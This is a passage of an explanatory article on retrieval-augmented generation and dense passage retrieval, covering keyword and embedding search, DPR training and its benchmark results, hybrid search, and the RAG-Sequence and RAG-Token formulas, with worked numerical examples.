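# Retrieval-augmented generation with dense passage retrieval, and why it struggles to combine facts from several documents

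## Answering questions from a large collection of text

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a way of answering questions with a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce more of it. A search component first fetches a few short pieces of text that look relevant to the question, and the model then writes its answer with those pieces as input. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (NLP stands for natural language processing). They tested it on tasks including open-domain question answering, which researchers had studied since at least 1999.

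In open-domain question answering, a system receives a factual question, such as "What is the currency of the UK?", and must return the answer, "pound", without being told which document contains it. In reading comprehension, by contrast, the system receives the right paragraph along with the question and only has to find the answer inside it. An open-domain system must handle questions about anything in the collection, which in most research is all of English Wikipedia.

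### A retriever and a reader

Systems that answer questions from a large collection of text usually have two components. A retriever selects a small number of texts, and a reader copies the answer from them. If the second component writes freely instead of copying, as in RAG, it is called a generator. An accurate reader compares every word of the question with every word of the text, which takes too much computation to do for millions of texts per question, so the retriever first uses a faster method to select the texts.

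Chen, Fisch and colleagues (2017), in *Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions*, built an influential early system, DrQA. Its retriever matched keywords against more than five million Wikipedia articles and returned five of them, and its reader, a neural network, picked the likeliest span of words as the answer. They tested it on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test in which people wrote each question while looking at a Wikipedia paragraph. Given that paragraph, the reader answered exactly right 69.5% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 49.4% when it was given the whole article, and to 27.1% when the system had to search all of Wikipedia. The five retrieved articles contained the answer for 77.8% of the questions, so much of the loss came after the search, when the reader chose from sentences on the right topic that did not hold the answer. Chen and colleagues also attribute some of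 the loss to the questions, many of which are ambiguous without the paragraph.

Later systems search for passages shorter than an article. Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, split a December 2018 copy of English Wikipedia into 21,015,324 passages of 100 words, each with the title of its article attached. The retriever scores every passage for the question and gives the reader the k passages with the highest scores, the "top k". In their experiments, k is mostly between 20 and 100. A larger k makes it more likely that one of the passages contains the answer, but it also gives the reader more irrelevant text.

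### Keywords and embeddings

For decades the standard way to score a text was to count the words it shared with the question. The best-known formula, BM25, dates from the 1990s and is still the baseline that newer methods have to beat. For each word in the question, BM25 adds to a passage's score if the passage contains that word. The amount depends mainly on how rare the word is in the collection, so "architect" adds more than "town", and "the" adds almost nothing. Repeated occurrences raise the score further, but each adds less than the one before. With one typical setting, a single occurrence in a passage of average length adds half of the most that a word can contribute, and ten occurrences add about nine tenths. BM25 also corrects for length, since a long text will contain more of any word by chance. The calculation is fast because the system prepares an index beforehand that lists the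 passages containing each word.

BM25 matches keywords without accounting for their meaning. Karpukhin and colleagues illustrate this with the question "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?" A passage saying that Sala Baker played the villain Sauron answers it, but BM25 cannot match "bad guy" to "villain".

An embedding is a list of numbers, also called a vector, that a neural network computes from a text. The network is trained to give texts with related content similar vectors. Karpukhin and colleagues use 768 numbers for each question and each passage. The system compares whole vectors, since the individual numbers have no meaning a person can read. To search, it turns the question into a vector and finds the passages whose vectors are most similar. The passage vectors do not depend on the question, so the system can compute them all in advance. This method is called dense retrieval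 to distinguish it from keyword search, which can also be described with vectors, but ones that have a position for every word in the vocabulary and are almost entirely zeros.

Matching by meaning is looser than matching by shared words, and it can miss passages that a keyword search would have found, for example when the question contains a rare name. How well dense retrieval works therefore depends on the training of the network that produces the vectors.

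### Knowledge in weights and knowledge in text

A language model can also answer questions without searching. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, encode many facts. Guu, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *REALM*, give the example of BERT, an early model from Google, which correctly fills the gap in "The ___ is the currency of the United Kingdom". Lewis and colleagues call the knowledge stored in the weights parametric memory, because the weights are the model's parameters, and the searchable index of passages non-parametric memory. A system that answers from its weights alone is "closed-book", and one that may look things up is "open-book".

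Parametric memory takes up a lot of room. Guu and colleagues compare closed-book versions of Google's T5 on a standard set of questions. The version with 223 million parameters answered 27.0% correctly, and the one with 11 billion, about 50 times the size, answered 34.5%. Their own open-book system reached 40.4% with 330 million parameters. This comparison leaves out the passages, which also have to be stored, but storing text on disk is cheap. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) still lists two other drawbacks of parametric memory: changing what a model has stored in its weights takes a lot of computation, and it is hard to trace where an answer came from. With an index, one can replace outdated passages and look at the passages behind an answer.

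RAG uses both the passages it retrieves and what its generator learned in training. This complicates any test of whether a system can combine documents, because a correct answer may come from either source.

### Two measures and two sets of questions

Researchers mostly judge the retriever by top-k accuracy, the share of questions for which at least one of the k retrieved passages contains the answer. In practice, a program checks whether the answer string occurs in the text, so it also counts passages that contain the string but don't answer the question. Lee, Chang and Toutanova (2019) give an example in *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering*. The expected answer to the question of how many districts Alabama has is "seven", and a string check accepts a passage stating that Alabama is one of seven states with a certain tax on food.

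Exact match, the usual measure for the final answer, is the share of questions on which the system's answer is identical to one of the reference answers after minor changes such as converting everything to lower case. It can be too strict, giving no credit for "a zone improvement plan code" when the reference is "Zone Improvement Plan". It also gives credit for the right words however the system arrived at them.

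Natural Questions is one of two commonly used question sets. It consists of real, anonymised queries to Google's search engine, each at least eight words long and typed by several users. Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues, in *Natural Questions*, showed each query to an annotator together with a Wikipedia page from the top five search results. The annotator marked the paragraph or table that answered the query and, where possible, a short answer within it. The open-domain version keeps only questions with short answers of at most five tokens (words or pieces of words), such as "What does the zip in zip code stand for?", and discards the page. This leaves 79,168 questions for training and 3,610 for the final test.

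Annotators for Natural Questions had to mark "no answer" when a page contained the information but spread it over more than one paragraph or table. This rule removed such questions, so a high score on the dataset is weak evidence that a system can combine facts from two passages.

TriviaQA (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) is a collection of about 95,000 questions from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites. Quiz enthusiasts wrote the questions already knowing the answers, and Joshi and colleagues later gathered documents that might support those answers. The questions tend to be long and full of clues. One describes the Dodecanese Campaign of the Second World War, including the islands and sea involved, and the answer is the 1961 commando film it inspired, *The Guns of Navarone*. In a sample of 100 questions paired with Wikipedia text, 40% needed information from more than one sentence. Answering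 these is closer to combining facts from several documents, although the sentences may well be next to each other in the same article.

### The library example

The following question and passages are invented. The question is: "In which town was the architect of the Larne Street Library born?" Suppose the collection contains these passages:

- Passage A: Ada Quill designed the Larne Street Library.
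- Passage B: Ada Quill was born in Torvik.
- Passage C: The architect of another library was born in Melby.

The answer is Torvik, but no single passage establishes it. Passage A gives the architect's name but not her birthplace. Passage B gives Ada Quill's birthplace but doesn't connect her with any library. Passage C is a distractor. It mentions an architect, a library, a birth and a town in one sentence, but it is about the wrong building. Researchers call this a multi-hop question, where each hop is a sub-question and the fact that answers it (here, who designed the library and where she was born).

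Because the names are invented, no model can have learned Ada Quill's birthplace in training, so the answer has to come from the passages.

The example also shows what the two measures leave out. Top-k accuracy checks whether the string "Torvik" appears in the retrieved passages, so a retriever that returns passage B but misses passage A counts as correct. If the reader then picked Torvik over Melby by luck, its answer would also count as correct under exact match. A retriever that returns passage A but misses passage B scores zero, even though passage A contains the name needed to find passage B.

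### Learned search before dense passage retrieval

Until 2019, most open-domain question-answering systems resembled DrQA, using a keyword search to select passages and a neural reader to find the answer in them. Training made the readers more capable but did not change the search. If the search missed the passage containing the answer, the reader could not recover it.

Lee and colleagues at Google were the first to train the retriever and the reader together using only questions and their answers. Their system is called ORQA, for Open-Retrieval Question Answering. A retriever that starts with random vectors returns random passages out of 13 million, and almost none of them contain the answer, so it has nothing to learn from. Lee and colleagues therefore first trained the retriever on the inverse cloze task, which needs no questions. They took a sentence out of a passage, treated it as a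 question, and trained the retriever to pick the original passage from a batch of candidates. In their example, the sentence compares an animal's speed and stamina with those of horses, and the retriever has to find the passage about zebras even though the sentence doesn't contain the word "zebra".

Training leaves the sentence in its passage one time in ten, so that the retriever also learns that matching words are a good sign of relevance. Removing the sentence every time lowered exact match on Natural Questions by almost 10 points, and never removing it lowered exact match by 6.

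After the warm-up, ORQA beat BM25 with a comparable reader on Natural Questions, 33.3% to 26.5% exact match, but lost on TriviaQA, 45.0% to 47.1%. Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to who wrote the questions. Someone searching Google does not know the answer and often does not know what words the answering passage will use, whereas a quiz author knows both and includes hints, which suits a method that counts words. ORQA also represented each passage with only 128 numbers, too few to keep every detail. Asked for the publication date of one *Diary of a Wimpy Kid* book, it returned the date of a different book in the series, while BM25 answered correctly.

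REALM, by Guu and colleagues, moved retriever training into the language model's pre-training, the long first phase in which the model learns from raw text. REALM hides a name or a date in a sentence, retrieves passages, and predicts the missing words. Training raises a passage's score for that sentence if the prediction is better with that passage than the average over the passages the retriever might have chosen, and lowers it if the prediction is worse. In one example, the missing word is "Fermat" in a sentence about constructing a triangle with straightedge and compass because 3 is a Fermat prime. BERT, which has no retrieval, gave the word a probability of about 1 in 10^14. REALM found a passage on another Fermat prime, 257, and the probability rose to 0.129.

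This gave the 40.4% on Natural Questions quoted above, the best result of its time, but it took a lot of computation. Whenever the network that produces passage vectors changes, all 13 million stored vectors become slightly out of date. Guu and colleagues had to recompute them about every 500 steps of a 200,000-step training run, using 64 of Google's specialised processors for training and another 16 for recomputing. When they recomputed the vectors 30 times less often, exact match on their development questions fell from 38.2% to 28.7%.

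Karpukhin and colleagues, who were mostly at Facebook, doubted that ORQA's extra pre-training was necessary. They pointed out that it takes a lot of computation, that an ordinary sentence may be a poor substitute for a question, and that ORQA never adjusts its passage vectors using real questions and answers. They tried training on existing pairs of questions and passages instead.

In 2026, companies use RAG to let language models answer questions from the companies' own documents, which are often outdated or contradict one another (Sayyad, 2026, *Companies can build RAG in days*). Some of these systems now search repeatedly, because one search for the specifications of a project's server may find only the server's ID (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026, *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG*).

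## Dense passage retrieval: finding passages by comparing vectors

Karpukhin and colleagues trained the Dense Passage Retriever (DPR) on pairs of questions and passages. It became the search component of the first RAG model and of many later question-answering systems. DPR uses BERT without changing its network design and compares texts by taking the dot product of their vectors. Its accuracy depends mostly on the choice of training examples.

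### Two encoders and one score

DPR uses two copies of BERT with separate weights, one to encode questions and the other to encode passages. BERT adds a special marker to the start of a text and computes a vector for the marker and for every token. DPR keeps only the marker's vector, which has 768 numbers, so that vector has to summarise the whole text. The passage encoder's input also includes the title of the article the passage comes from, so a passage beginning "She was born in Torvik" can match a question about Ada Quill if it comes from the article about her.

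The score of a passage for a question is the inner product of their two vectors. The system multiplies the first number of one by the first number of the other, does the same for the second numbers and so on, and adds up the 768 results:

score(q, p) = q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + … + q₇₆₈p₇₆₈

If the vectors had only three numbers, a question (1, 2, 0) would score 2 + 2 + 0 = 4 with a passage (2, 1, 3) and 0 + 2 + 0 = 2 with a passage (0, 1, 5).

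A cross-encoder, a network that reads the question and the passage together, is more accurate, but its output for a passage depends on the question, so the system would have to run it on all 21 million passages for every question. Comparing vectors by inner product lets the system encode the passages in advance, separately from the question. When a question arrives, the system runs BERT once, on the question, and the rest is multiplication and addition.

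The drawback is that the passage encoder has to compress 100 words into 768 numbers before the question is known. The vector for "Ada Quill was born in Torvik" has to match both a question about Ada Quill's birthplace and one about people from Torvik.

DPR searches the vectors with FAISS, an open-source library from Facebook. FAISS links each vector to similar ones in a network and follows the links towards the best match, which avoids computing all 21 million scores. On one server, DPR found the top 100 passages for 995 questions per second. BM25 handled 23.7 questions per second on each processor thread, but this comparison favours DPR because its whole index was in memory, while BM25 read its index from files.

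DPR's index takes much longer to prepare than a keyword index. Computing the passage vectors took 8.8 hours on eight graphics processors (GPUs), and linking them took another 8.5 hours on one server. A keyword index of the same passages took about half an hour to build. At four bytes per number, the vectors alone fill about 65 gigabytes.

### The training loss

Before training, inner products of BERT's vectors are a poor guide to which passage answers a question. Each training example consists of a question, one passage that answers it (the positive) and several that do not (the negatives). The training turns the scores into a probability for the positive passage, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

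probability = e^(score of positive) / (e^(score of positive) + sum of e^(score) over the negatives)

loss = −ln(probability)

Suppose the question is "Who was the architect of the Larne Street Library?" and its positive is passage A, "Ada Quill designed the Larne Street Library." Passage A scores 5, and two passages that belong to other questions score 3 and 1. The exponentials of these scores are about 148.4, 20.1 and 2.7, which sum to 171.2. The probability of passage A is 148.4 / 171.2, or about 0.87, and the loss is about 0.14. Training would change the weights only slightly, because the right passage already scores well above the others.

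Passage C, which is about the architect of another library, has a score of 4. The exponential of 4 is 54.6, so adding passage C raises the total to 225.8. The probability of passage A falls to about 0.66 and the loss rises to 0.42, although passage A's score is unchanged.

The size of the correction to each negative is the slope of the loss with respect to its score, which equals that negative's share of the total. Passage C has a share of 24%, and the other two have 9% and 1%. Most of the correction therefore comes from the passage that is easiest to confuse with the right one, and a negative on an unrelated topic has almost no effect.

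For Natural Questions, Karpukhin and colleagues matched the paragraphs that annotators had marked to their own passages and dropped the questions they couldn't match, leaving 58,880 of 79,168. TriviaQA has no marked passages, so they used the highest-ranked BM25 passage that contained the answer string. Such a passage may contain the string only by chance, but when they tried the same method on Natural Questions, retrieval accuracy fell by only about one point.

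### Choosing the negatives

In principle, every other passage in Wikipedia is a negative, but a training step can only include a few. DPR gets most of its negatives from the training batch, the group of questions processed together. With a batch of 128, it encodes 128 questions and their 128 positive passages, then scores every question against every passage, for a total of 16,384 scores. Each question's negatives are the 127 passages that belong to the other questions, so they need no extra encoding.

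DPR adds one "hard" negative per question, a passage that BM25 ranks highly but that does not contain the answer. All questions in the batch also share these passages, so each question has 127 + 128 = 255 negatives.

Karpukhin and colleagues compared several ways of choosing negatives on the Natural Questions development set. The figures are top-k accuracy in per cent.

| Negatives for each question | Top 5 | Top 20 | Top 100 |
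|---|---|---|---|
| 7 random passages | 47.0 | 64.3 | 77.8 |
| 7 high-ranking BM25 passages | 50.0 | 63.3 | 74.8 |
| 7 other questions' passages, from the whole training set | 42.6 | 63.1 | 78.3 |
| 7 other questions' passages, from the same batch | 51.1 | 69.1 | 80.8 |
| 127 other questions' passages, from the same batch | 55.8 | 73.0 | 83.1 |
| The same 127, plus 128 BM25 passages | 65.8 | 78.0 | 84.9 |

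Taking the seven passages from the same batch raised top-5 accuracy from 42.6% to 51.1%. Karpukhin and colleagues think this helps because it creates more training pairs. The BM25 negatives added 10 points to top-5 accuracy but only 1.8 points to top-100 accuracy, so they mostly help the system tell the right passage from close competitors it would have retrieved anyway. Using two BM25 negatives per question worked no better than using one.

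Other choices made less difference. Scoring by the straight-line distance between vectors worked about as well as the inner product, and another common loss function gave similar results. More training data helped, but a thousand pairs were enough for DPR to beat BM25.

### Results against keyword search

On the Natural Questions test set, DPR's top 20 passages contained the answer 78.4% of the time, against 59.1% for BM25. On TriviaQA the figures were 79.4% and 66.9%. DPR also led on two smaller sets of questions. It did worse only on SQuAD, with 63.2% against 68.8% for BM25.

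Karpukhin and colleagues give two reasons why DPR does worse than BM25 on SQuAD. The annotators wrote the questions while looking at the passages, so the two share many words, which favors BM25. The questions also come from only about 500 Wikipedia articles, so the training examples are a very biased sample of the passages the retriever has to search.

DPR and BM25 also make different mistakes. When asked for the body of water between England and Ireland, BM25 returned a passage about British cycling that mentions both countries, while DPR returned one about the Irish Sea. When asked who plays Thoros of Myr in *Game of Thrones*, BM25 found the right passage because the name is rare, while DPR returned a biography of a Norwegian actor who was not in the series.

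In *A Replication Study of Dense Passage Retriever*, Ma, Sun and colleagues (2021) ran the published DPR models with their own search software. Their DPR scores matched the originals almost exactly, but their BM25 baseline scored higher than the original. It reached 62.9% instead of 59.1% on Natural Questions, still far behind DPR, and 76.4% instead of 66.9% on TriviaQA, within 2.5 points of DPR. They could not find the reason for the higher BM25 scores because the code for the original baseline was not public.

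Hybrid search, which ranks passages by a weighted sum of their BM25 and DPR scores, also did better in the replication. In the original experiments it made results on Natural Questions slightly worse, but Ma and colleagues used it to raise top-20 accuracy from 79.5% to about 82.6%. Of all the passages in either method's top-20 list, only about 6% were in both. Combining two searches can help a lot when both are fairly accurate and return mostly different passages.

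DPR's accuracy on new kinds of questions depends on how much they differ from the questions it was trained on. When Karpukhin and colleagues trained it only on Natural Questions and tested it on the two smaller sets, it scored 3 to 5 points below their best models. *Towards Universal Dense Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, Sciavolino's 2021 master's thesis at Princeton, made the same comparison on larger sets. The model trained on Natural Questions had a top-20 accuracy of 70.4% on TriviaQA and 48.9% on SQuAD, while DPR models trained on those datasets reached 79.4% and 63.2%. Its TriviaQA accuracy was also lower than that of Ma and colleagues' BM25, which needs no training.

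### The reader

The retriever passes up to 100 passages to a reader, a third BERT network that reads the question together with one passage at a time. The reader gives each passage a selection score, which estimates how likely it is to be the right one. For each token, it also computes the probability that the answer starts there and the probability that it ends there. A span's score is the start probability of its first token multiplied by the end probability of its last. The reader picks the passage with the highest selection score and copies the best span from it, even if another passage contains a higher-scoring span.

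With this reader, DPR answered 41.5% of Natural Questions exactly right. BM25 with the same kind of reader answered 32.6%, so the better search accounts for about nine points. The previous best, REALM, scored 40.4%. Karpukhin and colleagues also trained the retriever and the reader together, as ORQA does, and got 39.8%.

The system still answered more than half of the questions wrong, although the top 100 passages contained the answer string for 85.4% of all questions. Flaws in the two measures explain part of this gap, but much of the loss happens after the search. Ma and colleagues recovered about three points of exact match without retraining anything, by adding the retriever's score to the reader's selection score and summing an answer's scores when it came from several passages. A reader of this kind can thus benefit from passages that repeat an answer, but it still cannot combine parts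 of an answer from different passages.

### Rare names

DPR often misses the answers to simple questions about named entities, as it did in the Thoros of Myr example. In *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers*, Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues (2021) built a collection called EntityQuestions by taking facts from Wikidata, a database of statements about people, places and things, and turning them into questions with 24 fixed templates, such as "Where was Arve Furset born?" Each question is about one named entity and needs only one fact. BM25 found the answer in its top 20 passages 72.0% of the time, compared with 49.7% for DPR trained on Natural Questions and 56.7% for DPR trained on four datasets. BM25 led DPR by 75.3% to 25.4% on birthplaces and by 89.7% to 35.6% on spouses.

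Sciavolino and colleagues then grouped the entities by how many links in Wikipedia point to them. DPR did well on the most common entities but quickly got worse as entities became rarer, while BM25 was much less affected. DPR also did better on entities that had appeared in its training questions.

Sciavolino and colleagues tested whether DPR's errors came from the names or the type of question by training it further on up to 8,000 birthplace facts that had no words in common with the test facts. For people who were not in the training data, top-20 accuracy on birthplaces rose from 25.4% to 73.9%, close to BM25. Training on "Where was she born?" worked as well as training on "What is her birthplace?" Accuracy still reached 72.8% when only the passage encoder was trained, but just 45.4% when only the question encoder was, so most of the fault lay in the passage vectors. A plot showed that,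 before the extra training, the vectors of passages answering birthplace questions lay close together. If the vectors for two people's biographies are almost the same, no question vector can reliably pick out one of them.

The improvement from training on birthplace questions did not carry over to other questions. Accuracy on Natural Questions fell from 80.1% to 62.8%, and the average over all 24 question types in EntityQuestions rose only to 56.2%. Mixing in the old questions preserved more of the old accuracy but cancelled the gain on EntityQuestions. The most promising result, 68.4%, came from combining a separate question encoder for each question type with a passage encoder trained on PAQ, a much more varied set of automatically generated questions.

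This weakness matters for combining documents. After a system learns from passage A that Ada Quill designed the library, it still has to answer "Where was Ada Quill born?" This is a question about a rare name, a type of question on which DPR did very badly.

*Salient Phrase Aware Dense Retrieval* (2021) tackles the problem by training a dense model to imitate keyword search and combining its vectors with DPR's. On EntityQuestions, this raised top-20 accuracy, averaged over questions rather than question types, from DPR's 56.6% to 74.0%, compared with 70.8% for BM25 and 73.3% for DPR and BM25 combined. Vectors can therefore capture rare names if the model is trained to do so.

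### What the training adds to BERT

*Dense Passage Retrieval: Is it Retrieving?* (Reichman and Heck, 2024) compared BERT before and after DPR training. Reichman and Heck froze each network and trained a simple classifier on its internal values to choose the right passage for a question from two to five candidates. With two candidates, the classifier was right 84% of the time on ordinary BERT and 82% on DPR's version. With five, it was right 61% and 56% of the time. By this test, DPR training does not make BERT better at recognising a relevant passage. However, it does make more neurons active for each question, which Reichman and Heck interpret as more routes to the same stored knowledge.

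They then used three editing methods to overwrite individual facts in BERT with false ones, and trained the edited network for DPR. Depending on the method, 81% to 100% of the facts they had successfully removed were still missing after training. They conclude that the knowledge already stored in a network limits what it can retrieve.

This conclusion seems too strong. In the birthplace experiment, DPR learned to find passages about people whose names shared no words with its training facts, and many of these people were obscure. A retriever can find a biography by matching the name and recognising that the text gives a birthplace, without having stored where the person was born. The editing experiment also measures success with the same classifier that chooses between passages, and editing may damage more than the one fact. The results support the narrower claim that DPR training mainly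 reorganises abilities BERT already has. That would also explain how a thousand examples could be enough to beat BM25.

### Better negatives

The quickest progress after DPR came from changing the negatives. In training, DPR compares the right passage with 255 others, but in use it has to find that passage among 21 million. *RocketQA* (Qu, Ding and colleagues, 2020), a training method from Baidu, is meant to narrow this difference. It first shares passage vectors among all the GPUs used in training, so that each question has the passages on every GPU as negatives, not just those on its own.

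BM25 supplies negatives that look right to a keyword search, but the most useful negatives should be the ones that the dense retriever itself confuses with the right passage. The obvious way to find them is to run the retriever and take its top passages, leaving out those marked as correct. Training on these negatives made the retriever much worse on MS MARCO, a set of real Bing queries with 8.8 million passages. Its mean reciprocal rank fell from 33.3 to 26.0 on a scale of 100. This measure gives each question a score of 1 if the first relevant passage is at the top of the list, 1/2 if it is second and so on, and averages the scores.

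Qu and colleagues found the reason when they examined top-ranked passages for 100 questions, looking only at passages that annotators had not marked as correct. About 70% of these passages answered the question or were highly relevant. Annotators had marked only 1.1 passages per question on average, so training was pushing relevant passages away from their questions.

To filter these out, Qu and colleagues trained a cross-encoder, which is slower but more accurate than the retriever, and kept only passages that it classified as irrelevant with high confidence. This raised the score to 36.4. They also used the cross-encoder to label passages for up to 1.7 million new questions, and training the retriever on these labels as well raised the score to 37.0.

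On Natural Questions, RocketQA reached a top-20 accuracy of 82.7%, compared with 78.4% for DPR and 81.9% for ANCE, which also picks negatives with the retriever during training. The final answers improved less. Exact match rose from 41.5% to 42.0% with DPR's own reader, and to 42.8% with a reader retrained on RocketQA's passages.

### Embedding models and hybrid search by late 2026

DPR's scores are now out of date. In 2021, as Sciavolino and colleagues noted, dense retrievers still trailed BM25 on most of the datasets in BEIR, a collection of search tests that ranges from scientific claims to financial questions. *The Fusion Tax* (Chauhan and Agarwal, 2026) compared a carefully checked BM25 with current models on seven of these datasets. BGE-small, a dense model less than a third the size of either of DPR's encoders, with 33 million parameters, scored higher than BM25 on all seven.

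Embedding models have also become general products. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) calls MTEB, the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark, their de facto reference leaderboard. It tests models on fixed datasets so that their scores are comparable. The models' vectors are longer than DPR's, which have 768 numbers. *Algorithm Selection with Zero Domain Knowledge via Text Embeddings* (2026) lists 3,072 for the models of Google and OpenAI and 4,096 for Qwen3-Embedding-8B, whose weights are public. Some models also handle more than text. *Gemini Embedding 2* (2026) presents a multimodal model built from Google's Gemini.

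The standard measure on BEIR is nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 100 and rises as relevant documents appear nearer the top of the first ten results. Abdallah, Ali and Jatowt (2026) collected the published averages in *UIBK-Embedding*. Dense models of up to 250 million parameters score between about 53 and 56, and Qwen3-Embedding-8B, with 7.6 billion, scores 62.8. Larger models don't always score higher, since the smallest Qwen3 model has 596 million parameters and scores 55.5. The averages may overstate how well current models perform, because several of them, including Abdallah and colleagues' own, were trained on data from some of the datasets that BEIR uses.

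The weakness on exact names has shrunk but not disappeared. *Dense Retrievers Can Fail on Simple Queries* (2025) reports a test with 404 short Chinese queries over 3,024 image captions. Every dense model beat BM25 overall, by about 10 to 20 points of nDCG@10. But on queries that named a single entity, BM25 did better than a small dense model 40% of the time and worse 28% of the time. One query, "purple flower", brought up captions about purple butterflies. Further training on keywords made the small model the best on this test, but lowered its score on searches for video titles from 69.9 to 61.6. The birthplace experiment showed a similar trade-off.

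Late interaction keeps more detail by storing a vector for every token instead of one for the whole text. For each token of the question, the system finds the most similar token vector in the passage, and the passage's score is the sum of these best matches. A rare name in the question can then match the same name in the passage directly. Abdallah and colleagues trained a dense model and a late-interaction model from the same starting network on the same data. The dense model was better when a long query had to match as a whole, such as an argument for which the user wants a counterargument, while the late-interaction model was better when the match depended on a single name or phrase.

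Their own model computes both scores and adds them. With 179 million parameters, it averages 59.8 on BEIR, higher than any other model of its size. On a version of BEIR without the overlapping training data, it averages 61.6, against 60.4 for the next-best small model, and leads on 8 of 12 datasets. Token vectors also need more storage and search time. For about 58,000 documents, the index of one late-interaction model took 574 megabytes, against 169 for a dense model, and a search took 4.4 milliseconds instead of 0.04. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (2025) argues that, however a model is trained, the length of a single vector limits which sets of passages a search can return together.

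Ma and colleagues' other remedy, adding BM25, has become normal practice. Chauhan and Agarwal found that most current search software recommends hybrid search in its documentation, usually with reciprocal rank fusion. This method scores each passage by adding 1/(60 + its rank) from the BM25 list and the dense retrieval list. Because it uses only ranks, the first passage in a list gets the same value whether its original score was far above the second passage's or barely above it.

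Rank fusion beat BGE-small alone on only two of the seven datasets, the two where BM25 and BGE-small were about equally good. A weighted sum of the BM25 and BGE-small scores, with 70% of the weight on BGE-small, beat BGE-small alone on average across all seven. On financial questions, BM25 scored 23.6, BGE-small 38.5, rank fusion 36.7 and the weighted sum 40.9.

These averages include many queries on which hybrid search did worse. Depending on the dataset, even the weighted sum ranked relevant documents lower than the dense model alone did on 8% to 21% of queries, and higher on 12% to 72%. On at most 7% of the queries in any dataset, BM25 had a relevant document in its top ten and the dense model did not. The weighted sum usually pushed that document down because it gave the dense model a heavy weight. Larger dense models did not remove the problem, and Chauhan and Agarwal could not reliably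 predict from a query whether combining the searches would help.

Many systems now pass the results of the first search to a cross-encoder, which reads each result together with the question and reranks the candidates. When Chauhan and Agarwal did this with the top 30 candidates, hybrid and dense-only search scored within about one point of each other, except where BM25 and the dense model had performed about equally well before reranking. They advise testing BM25 and dense search on one's own documents before deciding whether to combine them.

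## Retrieval-augmented generation: the passage as a hidden variable

The reader in the DPR system can only copy a span from one passage. In 2020 Lewis and colleagues kept the retriever but replaced the reader with a language model that generates text freely. They trained the two together on pairs of questions and answers. The passage is a hidden, or latent, variable because the answer depends on it but the training data do not record which passage to use. RAG calculates how likely the answer is given each retrieved passage and adds up the results, giving more weight to passages that the retriever scores highly.

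### The retriever and the generator

The retriever starts with the weights that DPR had after training on Natural Questions and TriviaQA, and it searches the same 21 million Wikipedia passages. RAG turns its scores into probabilities much as DPR does in training. For a question x, a passage z has the probability

p(z | x) = e^(score of z) / sum of e^(score) over the retrieved passages

In principle the sum should run over all 21 million passages, but Lewis and colleagues include only the top k. They set k to 5 or 10 during training and up to 50 in use. This is a good approximation if the other passages have probabilities close to zero.

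The generator is BART-large, a language model with about 400 million parameters that Facebook trained to restore deliberately damaged text. Its encoder reads the input, and its decoder writes the output one token at a time. At each step the decoder gives every possible next token a probability that depends on the input and the tokens already written.

RAG joins the question and one passage into a single input text. If the retriever returns ten passages, BART processes ten texts separately, and RAG combines only the resulting probabilities. Meta AI's *Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2020), the post that announced the model, uses the term "late fusion" for this.

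### One passage per answer or one per token

RAG comes in two versions. RAG-Sequence uses the same passage for the whole answer. For each passage, it multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in the answer, which gives the probability of the whole answer with that passage. It then adds up these products, each weighted by the probability of its passage:

p(y | x) ≈ Σ_z [ p(z | x) × Π_i p(yᵢ | x, z, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁) ]

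Here y is the answer and yᵢ is its i-th token. Σ_z is the sum over the retrieved passages, and Π_i is the product over the tokens of the answer.

RAG-Token can use a different passage for each token. It does the weighted sum over passages separately for every token and then multiplies the sums:

p(y | x) ≈ Π_i [ Σ_z p(z | x) × p(yᵢ | x, z, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁) ]

The two formulas give the same result when the answer is one token long. This applies to Lewis and colleagues' fact-checking task, where the model only has to output a label such as "supported" or "refuted".

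For longer answers the order of the two operations matters. Suppose the question is "Who designed the Larne Street Library?" The retriever returns passage A, "Ada Quill designed the Larne Street Library", and a new passage D, "Ada Moss runs the Larne Street Library". Suppose also that each word of a name is one token, and that the retriever and BART produce these probabilities:

| | With passage A | With passage D |
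|---|---|---|
| Probability of the passage | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| "Ada" as the first token | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| "Quill" after "Ada" | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| "Moss" after "Ada" | 0.02 | 0.8 |

For RAG-Sequence, the answer "Ada Quill" has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 with passage A and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 with passage D. The weighted sum is 0.6 × 0.81 + 0.4 × 0.05, or about 0.51.

For RAG-Token, "Ada" has a probability of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74, and "Quill" has 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. Their product is about 0.43.

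The gap arises because passage A predicted "Ada" better than passage D did. For this reason, RAG-Sequence in effect raises the weight of passage A from 0.6 to 0.73 before the next token. RAG-Token uses the original weights of 0.6 and 0.4 for every token, however badly a passage predicted the earlier ones. This also allows it to take neighbouring words from different passages.

### Decoding

Decoding means finding a likely answer, since no system can compute the probability of every possible one. RAG-Token decodes as any language model does. At each step it computes the weighted sum for every possible next token and picks the most likely one. After "Ada" in the example, "Quill" has probability 0.58 and "Moss" has 0.33, so the answer is "Ada Quill". The system can also use beam search, which keeps several promising partial answers at each step. Lewis and colleagues found that beam search did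 not improve short answers, and used it only for longer texts.

RAG-Sequence needs another procedure, because its formula adds up the probabilities of whole answers. The system first writes a candidate answer from each passage, in the example "Ada Quill" from passage A and "Ada Moss" from passage D. It then has to score each candidate with the passages that did not produce it. "Ada Moss" has a probability of 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018 with passage A and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 with passage D. Weighted by the passages' retrieval probabilities, these add up to about 0.17, against 0.51 for "Ada Quill".

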